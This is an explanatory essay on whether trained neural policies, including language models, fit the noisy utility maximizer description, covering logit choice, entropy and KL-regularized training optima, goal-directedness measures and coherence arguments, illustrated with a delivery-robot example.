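# Are trained neural policies noisy utility maximizers?

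## What a noisy utility maximizer is, and when the label says anything about a policy

A neural policy is the rule, stored in a trained neural network's weights, that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A chess network's policy gives a probability for every legal move, and a language model's policy gives one for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until the behavior scores well on some objective. The resulting function is far too large for anyone to read, so people who want to predict what the network will do look for a shorter description. A common one, from economics and psychology, treats the policy as an agent that scores outcomes on a single numerical scale and picks the action with the highest expected score, with some random error.

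A noisy utility maximizer, or noisy maximizer for short, is an agent that chooses the outcomes it ranks highest, apart from errors that have no further pattern. Its utility function is the numerical ranking, and the errors are the noise. If a trained policy were such an agent, a few numbers would be enough to predict its choices in new situations. Experiments can partly settle whether trained policies fit this description, but a loose enough version of it fits any policy, so we need to make it precise before an experiment can count for or against it.

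### Outcomes, expected utility and a spare battery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lays out the standard account of utility, which starts from a fixed set of consequences. A prospect assigns a probability to each consequence, and its value is the probability-weighted sum of the consequences' utilities: V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit this formula if they meet three conditions. First, the agent can compare any two prospects, and its comparisons never run in a circle. Second, no prospect is infinitely better than another, so for any three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Third, mixing the same prospect into both sides of a comparison, in equal proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference. The function u depends only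 on the consequences, not on the action that led to them or how the choice was described.

Suppose a neural policy controls a robot delivering a parcel across a large building. A shelf by the door holds a spare battery, and the robot can take it or set off at once. Let the utility be 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it arrives late. On a long route, the robot has a 0.90 chance of arriving on time if it sets off at once. Fetching the battery takes half a minute but makes the robot much less likely to run out of power on the way, which raises the chance to 0.92.

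The battery has no value in itself here, so the whole advantage of 0.02 comes from what it makes possible later. This advantage is an instrumental margin, which is the amount by which an action has higher expected utility because it gains means useful for later goals, such as resources or options. Staying switched on can also bring an instrumental margin, since a robot that has shut down delivers nothing. The margin depends on both the action and the situation. On a short route, the spare battery adds no safety and the detour cuts the chance of arriving on time from 0.99 to 0.985, so a maximizer with the same utility function leaves the battery behind.

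That reversal helps an observer distinguish an agent that takes batteries as a means from one that collects them for their own sake. Sometimes the two can't be distinguished. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) study agents in causal models, where arrows mark what influences what. An agent that optimizes a variable has an incentive to control the intermediate variables on the causal path to it, but its behavior may not look directed at them, because their best settings can differ from case to case. However, they prove that if the agent's decisions affect the goal only through the intermediate variables, its behavior looks at least as strongly directed at these as at the goal itself, so an observer can't tell the means from an end. This result doesn't apply to the robot, because its decision also affects delivery through the lost half-minute.

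### From random utility to the logit rule

A perfect maximizer takes the battery on every long route. Real choosers are less regular, and *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) describes how the psychologist Thurstone modeled this in 1927. He proposed that a person comparing two stimuli draws a scale at random each time and picks whichever stimulus is higher on it. Thurstone gave the scale values a normal distribution around fixed averages. The probability of choosing the first option is then Φ((v₁ − v₂)/σ), where v₁ and v₂ are the averages, σ measures the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The choice is close to a coin flip when the averages differ only slightly, and it becomes nearly certain as the difference grows.

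The general form of a noisy utility maximizer is the random-utility model, in which each option's utility U(a) gets a random shock ε(a) and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. McFadden points out that the model can be read in two ways. A single subject may draw a new utility function at every choice, or an experimenter may draw people at random from a population in which each person has a fixed utility function. Both readings give the same choice frequencies. Economists like this equivalence because it lets them treat each individual as perfectly rational. It is less convenient for a neural policy, as explained below.

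In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started from a requirement on the choice probabilities themselves rather than an assumption about shocks. The requirement, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. This implies that each option a has a positive weight v(a), and that the probability of choosing a is v(a) divided by the sum of the weights of all available options.

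The two approaches meet in one particular distribution. McFadden's survey reports his own result that independent shocks, all from the same distribution, produce Luce's formula if and only if that distribution has the cumulative form exp(−e^(−y)). He called it Weibull; the usual name today is Gumbel. The "if" half takes only a few lines. Give each shock a spread T, so that the probability of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x/T)), and write w(a) for exp(U(a)/T). The probability that option a's total, utility plus shock, falls below x is then

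F_a(x) = exp(−w(a)·e^(−x/T)).

Option a wins at the level x if its own total lands at x and every other total lands below x. The density of a's total is the derivative of F_a, and the chance that all the others fall below x is the product of their F's. Multiplying these together adds up the exponents, so that only the sum W of all the weights remains:

(w(a)/T)·e^(−x/T)·exp(−W·e^(−x/T)).

To get the overall probability that a wins, integrate over x. Substituting t = e^(−x/T) turns the integral into w(a) times the integral of e^(−Wt) from zero to infinity, and that equals w(a)/W. So

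P(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Σ exp(U(b)/T), summing over every option b.

This is the logit rule, also known as Boltzmann or softmax choice, and T is its temperature. The log-odds between two options equal their utility difference divided by T. The robot's utility difference is 0.02, so at a temperature of 0.1 the odds of taking the battery are e^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1, and the robot takes it 55% of the time. At 0.01 it takes the battery 88% of the time, and at zero it always does. The formula depends only on the ratio of utility to temperature, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. A claim that a network has a "low temperature" therefore means little until someone fixes the scale of its utilities.

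The same rule can also be derived without shocks. MacDermott and colleagues ask which policy an observer should expect from an agent when the observer knows only the agent's utility function and the average utility it achieves. By the principle of maximum entropy, the observer should expect the most random policy that reaches that average, because anything less random would require extra assumptions. For a single decision, that policy is the logit rule.

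They turn this into a measurement. Their example is a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting logit rule has an inverse temperature (1/T) of log 2, and it predicts the mouse's moves better than a coin flip by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the improvement is 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. This improvement measures how much the hypothesis "this animal is after the cheese" helps to predict what the animal does, which seems a reasonable test of any such hypothesis.

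### Why the label can be empty

Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability π(a) fits the definition of a noisy utility maximizer perfectly. If we define the utility of each action as T times the logarithm of π(a) and put this into the logit rule, the exponential undoes the logarithm. The probabilities already sum to one, so the rule returns exactly π(a).

The trick works however strange the behavior is. Suppose the robot takes the battery 70% of the time on Tuesdays and 10% of the time on other days, for no reason related to its deliveries. At a temperature of 1, the utility of taking the battery is log 0.7, or about −0.36, on Tuesdays and log 0.1, or about −2.30, on other days. These utilities are just the logarithms of the observed frequencies, so they don't help predict what the robot will do in a new building.

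This mistake is easy to make with language models, because the last step of the network turns scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula, and users can even set the temperature. But the scores are for pieces of text. Engineers build the softmax rule into the output layer, so sampling words this way doesn't show whether the model ranks outcomes in the world. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about deterministic policies. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every such policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

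Fixing the utilities independently, for instance by paying people in money, does not by itself make the model testable. Game theorists tried something close to this with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It extends the random-utility model to games: each player responds with some noise to the other players' noisy choices, and the rules of the game set the payoffs. The model became popular because it fitted laboratory data well. But Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that it "imposes no falsifiable restrictions", even under strong prior restrictions on the unobserved shocks. In any normal form game, where the players choose once and at the same time, one can reproduce any distribution of behavior by choosing suitable shocks. In an earlier version of the paper, Haile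 and colleagues called the good fit "uninformative".

In the robot example, suppose the margin is still 0.02 in favor of the battery, and the shock to the battery's relative appeal is −0.1 with probability 0.9 and +0.9 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, but nine times in ten it outweighs the margin and the robot leaves the battery behind, even though the battery has the higher utility. With enough freedom in the error, even known utilities predict nothing. The label therefore constrains a policy's behavior only if both the utilities and the noise are restricted.

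### Four restrictions that give it content

Four restrictions together make the label "noisy utility maximizer" informative about a policy, and experiments on language models now test several of them. A policy can violate any one of these restrictions while satisfying the other three.

Utility has to be assigned to outcomes, not to actions or wordings. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by measuring goal-directedness toward variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as the states of its environment. (They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.) In the mouse example, if the only outcome is cheese or no cheese, there are just three utility functions up to a change of scale: one assigns more utility to cheese, one assigns more to its absence, and one assigns the same to both. With so few options, the hypothesis can easily turn out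 wrong. For the robot, two actions with the same chance of a punctual delivery must have the same expected utility, whether a note on the shelf reads "take the spare" or "do not leave the spare behind".

Whether the label is informative depends largely on how finely we define outcomes. If "on time, on a Tuesday, with a battery from the left-hand shelf" counts as a separate outcome, the label becomes trivial again. A policy may also look aimless because it is strongly directed at something the observer did not think to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and they do not take a low score to show that a system lacks goals.

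The utility function also has to stay the same across contexts, and so does the temperature, unless the modeller has said beforehand what changes it. A new context doesn't change the value of each outcome, but it may change the probabilities, and with them the expected utilities, as the short route did for the robot. The modeller fits the function in some situations and tests it in others. Without that test, the modeller may be unable to tell quite different utility functions apart.

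MacDermott and colleagues ran a small experiment on a grid of four squares by ten, with a cliff along the top row, a start in one top corner, a goal in the other, and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward the edge. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy for each version. As the task got easier, the reward function that had produced the policy became a weaker explanation of it, since many other policies would also have earned high reward. The hypothesis that the agent values only the nearest goal squares remained a strong explanation, because the best policy heads for those squares. Blocking them off would presumably separate the two hypotheses, but nothing in the original setting does. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their score describes behavior only in the range of situations measured, and that two almost identical policies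 can get very different scores if an early difference sends them into different parts of the environment.

A language model that translates when told to translate and summarizes when told to summarize pursues different outcomes in the two cases, but this shouldn't count against its being a noisy utility maximizer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest including the instruction among the variables the utility function ranges over. This seems right as long as the instruction's role is stated. If every change of phrasing counts as a new instruction with a new utility function, then nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, and the restriction on utility functions rules nothing out.

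Another restriction concerns how choice probabilities change when an option is added. Its strict form is Luce's condition that the odds between the existing options stay the same. If the robot takes the battery twice as often as it leaves it, it should still do so when it can also wait for a colleague. Luce's condition follows from independent Gumbel shocks, but maximization itself doesn't require it. One weaker condition is regularity, under which a new option can lower the probabilities of existing options but can't raise any of them.

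A more complete condition, which McFadden calls the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, tests whether any random-utility model can fit the data. Three options have six possible strict rankings. The data meet the condition if some set of non-negative weights on those rankings, adding up to one, reproduces all the observed frequencies, from the pairs as well as from the full set. If such weights exist, the data could have come from an agent that draws a ranking at random and then picks the best available option. Otherwise, no random-utility model will fit. For large sets of options, the test requires too much computation to be feasible.

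The last restriction is that the error must have no predictable pattern. Economists' usage is misleading here because their error term includes whatever the analyst left out of the utility function. *Nested logit*, Bierlaire's lecture slides on transport choice, includes only travel time in the utility of a bus and leaves fare, frequency and comfort in the error. But a commuter who avoids the bus because of the fare isn't making a mistake. If a policy is a noisy utility maximizer, even a better-informed observer can't predict its errors. Once the observer knows the expected utilities and the temperature, also knowing the order of the options, the day of the week or the color of the shelf should not improve predictions of the policy's choices.

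Suppose two robots each leave the battery behind on 45% of long routes. One does so at random, and the other does so whenever the shelf is on its left, which is the case on 45% of those routes. Averaged over all routes, a logit rule with the same temperature fits both robots equally well. But the second robot shows a systematic departure, which is a deviation from the best action that recurs predictably in the same kind of situation. Here, the shelf's position predicts the deviation perfectly. An experiment can show that the features tested didn't reveal a pattern in a robot's errors, but it can't show that there is no pattern.

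### Red buses and blue buses

The independence condition is perhaps the one that policies are most likely to violate, and it is the easiest to draw the wrong conclusion from. The standard counterexample goes back to an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In Bierlaire's version, a commuter chooses between a car and a bus with equal travel times. Their utilities are equal, so the logit rule assigns each a probability of 1/2. If the city then paints half its buses red and the other half blue, there are three options of equal utility, and the rule assigns each 1/3. The bus's total share rises from 50% to about 67%, although only the paint has changed. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, points out that adding more colors keeps lowering the car's probability. With ten colors, it would be 1/11.

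We would instead expect a sensible commuter to choose the car with probability 1/2 and each color of bus with probability 1/4. But these frequencies break the independence condition, because adding the blue bus changes the odds between the car and the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. An analyst who used that condition to test for maximization would have to conclude that the commuter is not a maximizer.

The conclusion does not follow, and one can check this by writing down the rankings. Let the commuter draw one of four with equal probability each morning:

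- car, red bus, blue bus
- car, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, car
- blue bus, red bus, car

The car comes first in two of the four rankings and each bus in one, so the choice probabilities are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Without the blue bus, the car beats the red bus in two of the four rankings, so each has probability 1/2. A random-utility model therefore reproduces all these frequencies, with the commuter choosing the best available option on each morning's ranking.

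The error comes from assuming that the shocks are independent. Anything that makes the red bus unattractive on a given morning, such as rain at the stop, also makes the blue bus unattractive. Changing the shape of the shocks' distribution would not help. With independent normal shocks of equal spread, as in Thurstone's model, three equally good options still get a probability of 1/3 each, by symmetry. McFadden's survey gives the same example with a pony and two bicycles, and he concludes that no formula can get such cases right if it uses only average utilities and ignores which options resemble each other.

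The usual fix is the nested logit model, which groups similar options into a nest and gives them a shared shock as well as private ones. Let r be the spread of each bus's private shocks as a fraction of the total spread. The model then gives the car a probability of 1/(1 + 2^r). When r is 1, the buses share no shock and the probability is 1/3, as in the logit rule. It is about 0.41 when r is 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as r approaches 0. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, shows that models of this family are consistent with utility maximization under random shocks, and that in the limit as r approaches 0, the agent treats two equally good options of the same kind as a single option when comparing them with a third. Bierlaire fits both models to 2,544 choices among airline itineraries, with the two kinds of one-stop flight in their own nest. The nested model adds one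 parameter, and a standard test statistic is 35.4, well above the 3.84 needed to reject the plain logit rule.

This problem matters in practice for trained policies. A language model can express the decision to take the battery in hundreds of ways, and each wording is a separate option in the output layer. A logit rule over wordings with equal utilities would make the robot more likely to take the battery simply because English has many phrases for it. The analyst has to group the wordings by outcome before testing the policy, or the result will reflect how many phrases there are for each outcome.

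The nested model can also overstate the value of having options. It assigns a pair of equally good buses a slightly higher value than one bus, by log 2 times the private spread, because the better of two random draws is on average better than a single draw. This bonus is correct if the shocks are real passing tastes, but if they are mistakes, a second identical bus is worth nothing and the formula still adds the bonus. The method that MacDermott and colleagues use for tasks with many steps works backward from the last step with the same kind of formula, so it also gives extra value to states with more available actions. When such a model is used to study instrumental margins, some of the measured preference for open options may therefore come from the formula itself.

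So choices that violate the logit rule do not necessarily refute noisy maximization. A critic must show that they also violate the weaker condition, regularity. If adding a second bus to a choice between a car and a red bus raised the probability of choosing the red bus from 1/2 to 0.6, no distribution of rankings could produce that result, because any ranking that puts the red bus first among the three also puts it ahead of the car. The Indiana University lecture slides *Random Utility Models* note that mixed logit, which averages logit rules with different tastes, can violate independence but still satisfies regularity.

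Some policies that meet the weaker conditions are not noisy utility maximizers. A random-utility model cannot distinguish one agent with fluctuating tastes from a crowd of agents with fixed ones, so a network that behaves like a careful courier in half its runs and a hasty one in the other half could satisfy the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. But it would have no single utility function, and the definition of a noisy maximizer requires one stable function plus patternless error. Similar options can share shocks under that definition, as long as nobody can predict from the situation which way the shock will go. Switching between two stable characters violates it, at least if something in the prompt reveals which of them is at work. The modeller therefore has to say which options count as similar before seeing the choices, and use the same grouping on new menus.

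### Three positions

Defenders of noisy maximization hold that one stable utility function over outcomes, plus patternless error, predicts what a trained policy does across contexts, including contexts not used to fit the function. Others see a bundle of heuristics, which pick an action from a few cues, and habits, which repeat a response that training rewarded in similar situations. Neither heuristics nor habits compare the expected utilities of all the options. The bounded-rationality position holds that a policy pursues outcomes, but that limits on information, memory or computation push its choices away from the best action in predictable ways. Its name comes from Herbert Simon, who asked in 1955 for an account of rational behavior that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

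## The case for noisy maximization: training objectives, prediction and coherence

The case for noisy maximization rests on how engineers train policies, how well the description predicts behavior, and how inconsistent choices harm an agent. Only the argument from training leads specifically to the logit rule.

### The best policy under an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy toward actions that earn more reward, a number that a program assigns to what happens. A policy that maximizes only expected reward needs no randomness. It always takes the best action, and if several tie, it can divide probability among them in any way. Engineers often add a bonus for randomness so that the policy keeps trying alternatives during training. The bonus is based on entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. A coin flip between two actions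 has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, and a certain choice has an entropy of zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) introduced soft Q-learning, an algorithm that trains deep networks to maximize expected reward plus this bonus.

For a single decision, let Q(a) be the expected reward of action a, and let T be the weight of the entropy bonus. The best policy maximizes

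Σ π(a)Q(a) − T Σ π(a) log π(a),

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − T(log π(a) + 1) + λ = 0.

This makes log π(a) equal to Q(a)/T plus a constant, the same for every action. Normalizing gives π(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), which is the logit rule with expected reward as the utility and the weight of the bonus as the temperature. *S²AC* (2024) derives the same form for tasks with many steps. *Soft Q Network* (2019) notes that the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning as T goes to zero. When T is above zero, actions with equal expected reward get equal probability, whereas an ordinary learner may settle on one of them by accident.

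In a task with many steps, Q(a) covers everything that follows the action, including the entropy bonuses the policy will collect later. The objective therefore does reward keeping options open, whereas the same kind of formula can overvalue open options when an observer only uses it to describe an agent. Suppose the spare battery would also let the delivery robot choose later between two equally good corridors instead of having only one. At a temperature of 0.1, the extra choice is worth 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, which is more than three times the 0.02 that the battery adds to the chance of arriving on time. The ideal policy would take the battery 71% of the time instead of 55%. An observer who didn't know about the bonus would think the robot expected the battery to help the delivery much more than it does.

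### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models usually start with a network that already predicts text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward. The reward may come from a model of human raters' preferences or from a program that checks answers. Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the new policy π close to a reference policy π₀, the earlier version of the model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs y and is zero when the two policies are the same. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) expresses training on human preferences and training on checkable answers as one objective, in which only the source of the reward r(y) differs.

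The derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full, runs as before. With β as the weight of the penalty, the derivative condition is

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and its solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The log-odds between two outputs a and b are then

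log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

The second term on the right is the logit rule with temperature β. The first term is the reference policy's log-odds, which do not depend on the reward. This term arises from the penalty, which a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a bonus for outputs that are likely under the reference policy.

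The reference term can outweigh a small advantage in reward. Suppose the robot's reference policy takes the battery 20% of the time, and the reward difference is still 0.02. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy takes the battery only 23% of the time, even though the battery has the higher reward. With a weight of 0.01, it takes the battery 65% of the time, compared with 88% under the plain logit rule. The battery becomes the more likely choice only when the weight is below about 0.014.

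Defining the utility as r(y) + β log π₀(y) would restore a pure logit rule, but it would also give an unusual wording of a good answer a lower utility than a common wording of the same answer. This is again the trivial kind of utility function, which fits because it copies the behavior. It seems more honest to describe the optimum as a noisy maximizer with a built-in leaning toward the outputs π₀ favors. Predicting its choices then requires knowing both the reward and that leaning.

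Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, go further and doubt that reward maximization is the right way to view this training. On their reading, π₀ is a prior, exp(r(y)/β) is evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. They point out that maximizing reward without the penalty tends to produce repetitive, less fluent text, as researchers had seen in translation, summarization and dialogue. A fine-tuning method that minimizes a different divergence, and isn't reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to those of penalized RL. They conclude that this training succeeds because it brings the policy close to a target distribution. One can still fold the penalty into the reward, but then the reward for an output depends on the probability that the current policy gives it, which isn't true of any stable utility function over outcomes.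 A better defense of the noisy-maximizer view is that r itself stays fixed and the formula for the optimum is the same under either reading.

### How close training gets

Both formulas describe the best policy for an objective, which needn't be the policy that a network learns. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that a policy's value on the objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states the version for tasks with many steps, where the divergences at each step are added up and averaged over the situations that the policy itself visits. This supports the defender's case, because a network that nearly maximizes such an objective must, on average, behave much like the noisy maximizer.

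However, a network could be very close to the maximum average objective and still be indifferent to a small instrumental margin. For example, at a temperature of 0.1 with no reference term, the robot's ideal policy takes the battery 55% of the time. A robot that ignores the battery's benefit and flips a coin has a KL divergence of about 0.005 from the ideal policy, which lowers its objective by 0.0005. If long routes make up a tenth of its work, the average reduction is a tenth of that. Whether training eventually picks up such small differences depends on training time and on the noise in the training signal.

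Dymetman notes that a network may fall short of the optimum because it cannot represent the ideal policy, or because gradient methods fail to find the best policy it can represent. He shows the effect of the first problem with a very small example. A policy writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last symbols match. The reference policy earns the reward about 35% of the time. The new policy takes only the previous symbol as input, so it has no access to the first symbol when it writes the last.

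With a small penalty weight, the ideal policy would divide nearly all its probability among the nine correct sequences, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Dymetman's trained policy instead put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at a weight of 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at a weight of 0.1. These sequences just repeat the previous symbol, which is an easy way to be correct. He adds that gradient training still collapses at small weights when the policy can see all the earlier symbols and so could represent the ideal policy.

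Whether the trained policy fits the noisy-maximizer description depends on how we define the outcomes. The logit rule with a reference term fails badly if each sequence is a separate outcome, because six correct sequences now have almost no probability. But if the only outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect", the policy is a nearly perfect maximizer, and the sequence it produces most often is one of several equally good ways to be correct. The example is therefore evidence against a particular form of noise more than against maximization.

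Larger models can also stop far from their ideal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the ideal model for training on human preferences. The derivation assumes that raters themselves follow a logit rule, so the reward difference between two texts is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. The ideal model's odds of producing the first text rather than the second are the reference policy's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the first text. If three quarters of raters prefer a text that the reference policy makes ten times less likely than its rival, the ideal model still favors the rival by 10 to 3 at a weight β of 1, but favors the raters' choice by almost 6,000 to 1 at a weight of 0.1.

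Chen and colleagues then checked how often four open models gave the higher probability to the text that most raters preferred. On one dataset, the models did so for 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after correcting for text length. The median ideal figures ranged from 93% to 99% across the models, or from 73% to 98% with the correction. They trace much of the gap to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs of texts without a separate reward model. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

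The models are small and old by 2026 standards, with about seven billion parameters each, and part of the gap may arise because they were trained on the preferences of different raters from those in the test. The comparison also concerns the probabilities of particular texts, many of which the models would almost never write. It shows that we can't infer a network's choices from the formula for its optimum, but it doesn't show that the models lack stable preferences over outcomes.

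Dymetman notes that some developers have also dropped the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without an entropy bonus to replace it, the optimum is again a policy that never errs. If the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, any policy that is always right is optimal, however many different correct answers it gives. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure toward a few outcomes, and that a penalty only opposes it. For models trained this way, the objective supports calling them maximizers but not calling them noisy. The remaining randomness has to come from incomplete training, and no theorem shows that it is patternless.

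### Prediction as the test

A defender can also ignore the training objective and ask whether the description predicts what a policy does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, on which the mouse that reaches its cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

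The observer starts with a causal model in which the cheese's position influences the mouse's move, and the position and move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The candidate predictions are the logit rules for getting the cheese, one for each inverse temperature.

With a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the actual mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An inverse temperature of log 2 gives cheese a weight of 2 and its absence a weight of 1/2, so the logit rule also predicts cheese 80% of the time and has the same average utility. In general, the model fits best when its average utility matches the real agent's. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the fitted rule is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, a difference of 0.19. Ten such moves would typically favor the cheese hypothesis over coin-flipping by a factor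 of about seven.

Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling them should not change a policy's score. Refitting the temperature each time ensures this, because doubling the utilities just halves the fitted inverse temperature. MacDermott and colleagues show how the score changes if the inverse temperature is instead fixed at 1. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utilities raises the logit rule's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, though the mouse's behavior is unchanged. For the mouse that finds it 80% of the time, doubling them lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, worse than a coin flip, because the rule is now almost certain of cheese and gives each miss a very low probability.

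The score is zero for any outcome that the agent can't influence, even one that benefits it. But the score doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it, because a model with a negative inverse temperature predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, but they mention that the score could be made negative for agents that do worse than random. That change is necessary for judging whether a policy is a noisy maximizer, because a high score without a sign shows that a utility function helps predict the policy's choices, but not whether the policy raises or lowers that utility.

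In an experiment on their cliff grid, they replaced the best policy's actions with random ones at fixed rates from 10% to 90%. The score fell toward zero as the randomness grew, both when they supplied the true reward and when they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over positions that best explained the policy. The second result is more useful because observers aren't given a trained policy's utility function, and a search that found goals in random behavior would be worthless to them.

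Still, the noise in this experiment had no pattern because the experimenters designed it that way. It also wasn't logit noise. A robot that acts at random a fifth of the time, and optimally otherwise, picks the better of two options 90% of the time, whether that option is better by 0.02 or by 0.0002. A robot following the logit rule at a temperature of 0.1 picks the better option 55% of the time in the first case and 50.05% in the second. Both robots would count as goal-directed, but they respond very differently to small differences in instrumental value, and a single overall score doesn't distinguish them.

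The method has also been tested only on small problems so far. It requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable in large environments. They suggest that deliberately changing the situation could separate a policy's real goals from goals that only correlated with them in the original setting. For language models, researchers have instead fitted utilities to choices between described options, and the argument from prediction depends on how well those utilities predict new choices.

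### Inconsistent choices and lost value

The coherence argument requires neither a known training objective nor a fitted model. Suppose the robot prefers waiting at the north dock to the east, the east to the south, and the south to the north, and will spend a little charge on each move it prefers. It can circle all day, ending each lap where it began but with less charge. The robot is following a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the robot cares about and worse in none. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent avoids such losses only if its choices maximize the expectation of some utility function, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument at length. If training or self-correction removes dominated strategies, capable systems should come to look like expected-utility maximizers.

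In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objected that no theorem supports the crucial step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms amount to maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't involve losses. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar, but it also constructs the agent's probabilities. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that the undominated policies are exactly those that maximize expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

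Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the requirement that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He points out that an agent could instead have a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been indifferent, they would have preferred the egg with the dollar. An expected-utility maximizer can't have preferential gaps, so the coherence argument works only if such gaps lead to losses.

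The usual attempt is a money pump, a sequence of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The agent has a gap between the egg and the album, and another between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It might trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which would leave it a dollar worse off than if it had kept the egg. But it doesn't have to make the second trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that follows this rule keeps the album. He proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it foresees the offers and its own later choices.

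One reply comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money-pump arguments. He holds that what is rational at a given point depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach, so an egg it gave up earlier can't make the last trade irrational. Thornley answers that this may be a fair principle of rationality, but the coherence argument depends on predicting what AI systems will do, and a system that loses nothing by remembering its past choices may well take them into account.

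Thornley's answer seems right for a system that has a record of its choices, such as a language model whose earlier steps stay in its input. But a policy whose input includes only the present situation can't follow the rule.

Commenters on Thornley's post defended the coherence argument. Some thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since the theorems he lists do tie principles of choice to properties of agents. One found completeness reasonable and challenged him to describe a powerful, useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't look foolish. The same commenter added that a system could violate the axioms in one trivial case that never comes up and still be a maximizer for all practical purposes. Thornley replied that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent who isn't an expected-utility maximizer follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

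The point about trivial exceptions is fair if gaps are rare. But gaps matter most when one option is only slightly better, as when the instrumental margin is small. Under the logit rule at a temperature of 0.1, a margin of 0.02 raises the robot's chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 55%. A robot with a gap between the two options might stay at 50% until the margin became much larger. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of robot apart by improving one option in small steps.

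Even if a money pump argument is sound, it doesn't show how much training will do to remove inconsistencies. An inconsistency does no harm until some situation exposes it, and the effort of removing it could go into other skills. Training also penalizes an inconsistency only if it loses reward. The circling robot wastes charge and delivers late, so reinforcement learning will tend to stop it. In that case the pressure toward consistency comes from the reward, which is a single number and therefore already ranks all outcomes, so the coherence argument adds little to the argument from training objectives. If the reward treats two late deliveries alike, there is no such pressure, and the robot can have a preferential gap between them or an arbitrary preference.

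## The case for heuristics and habits bound to context

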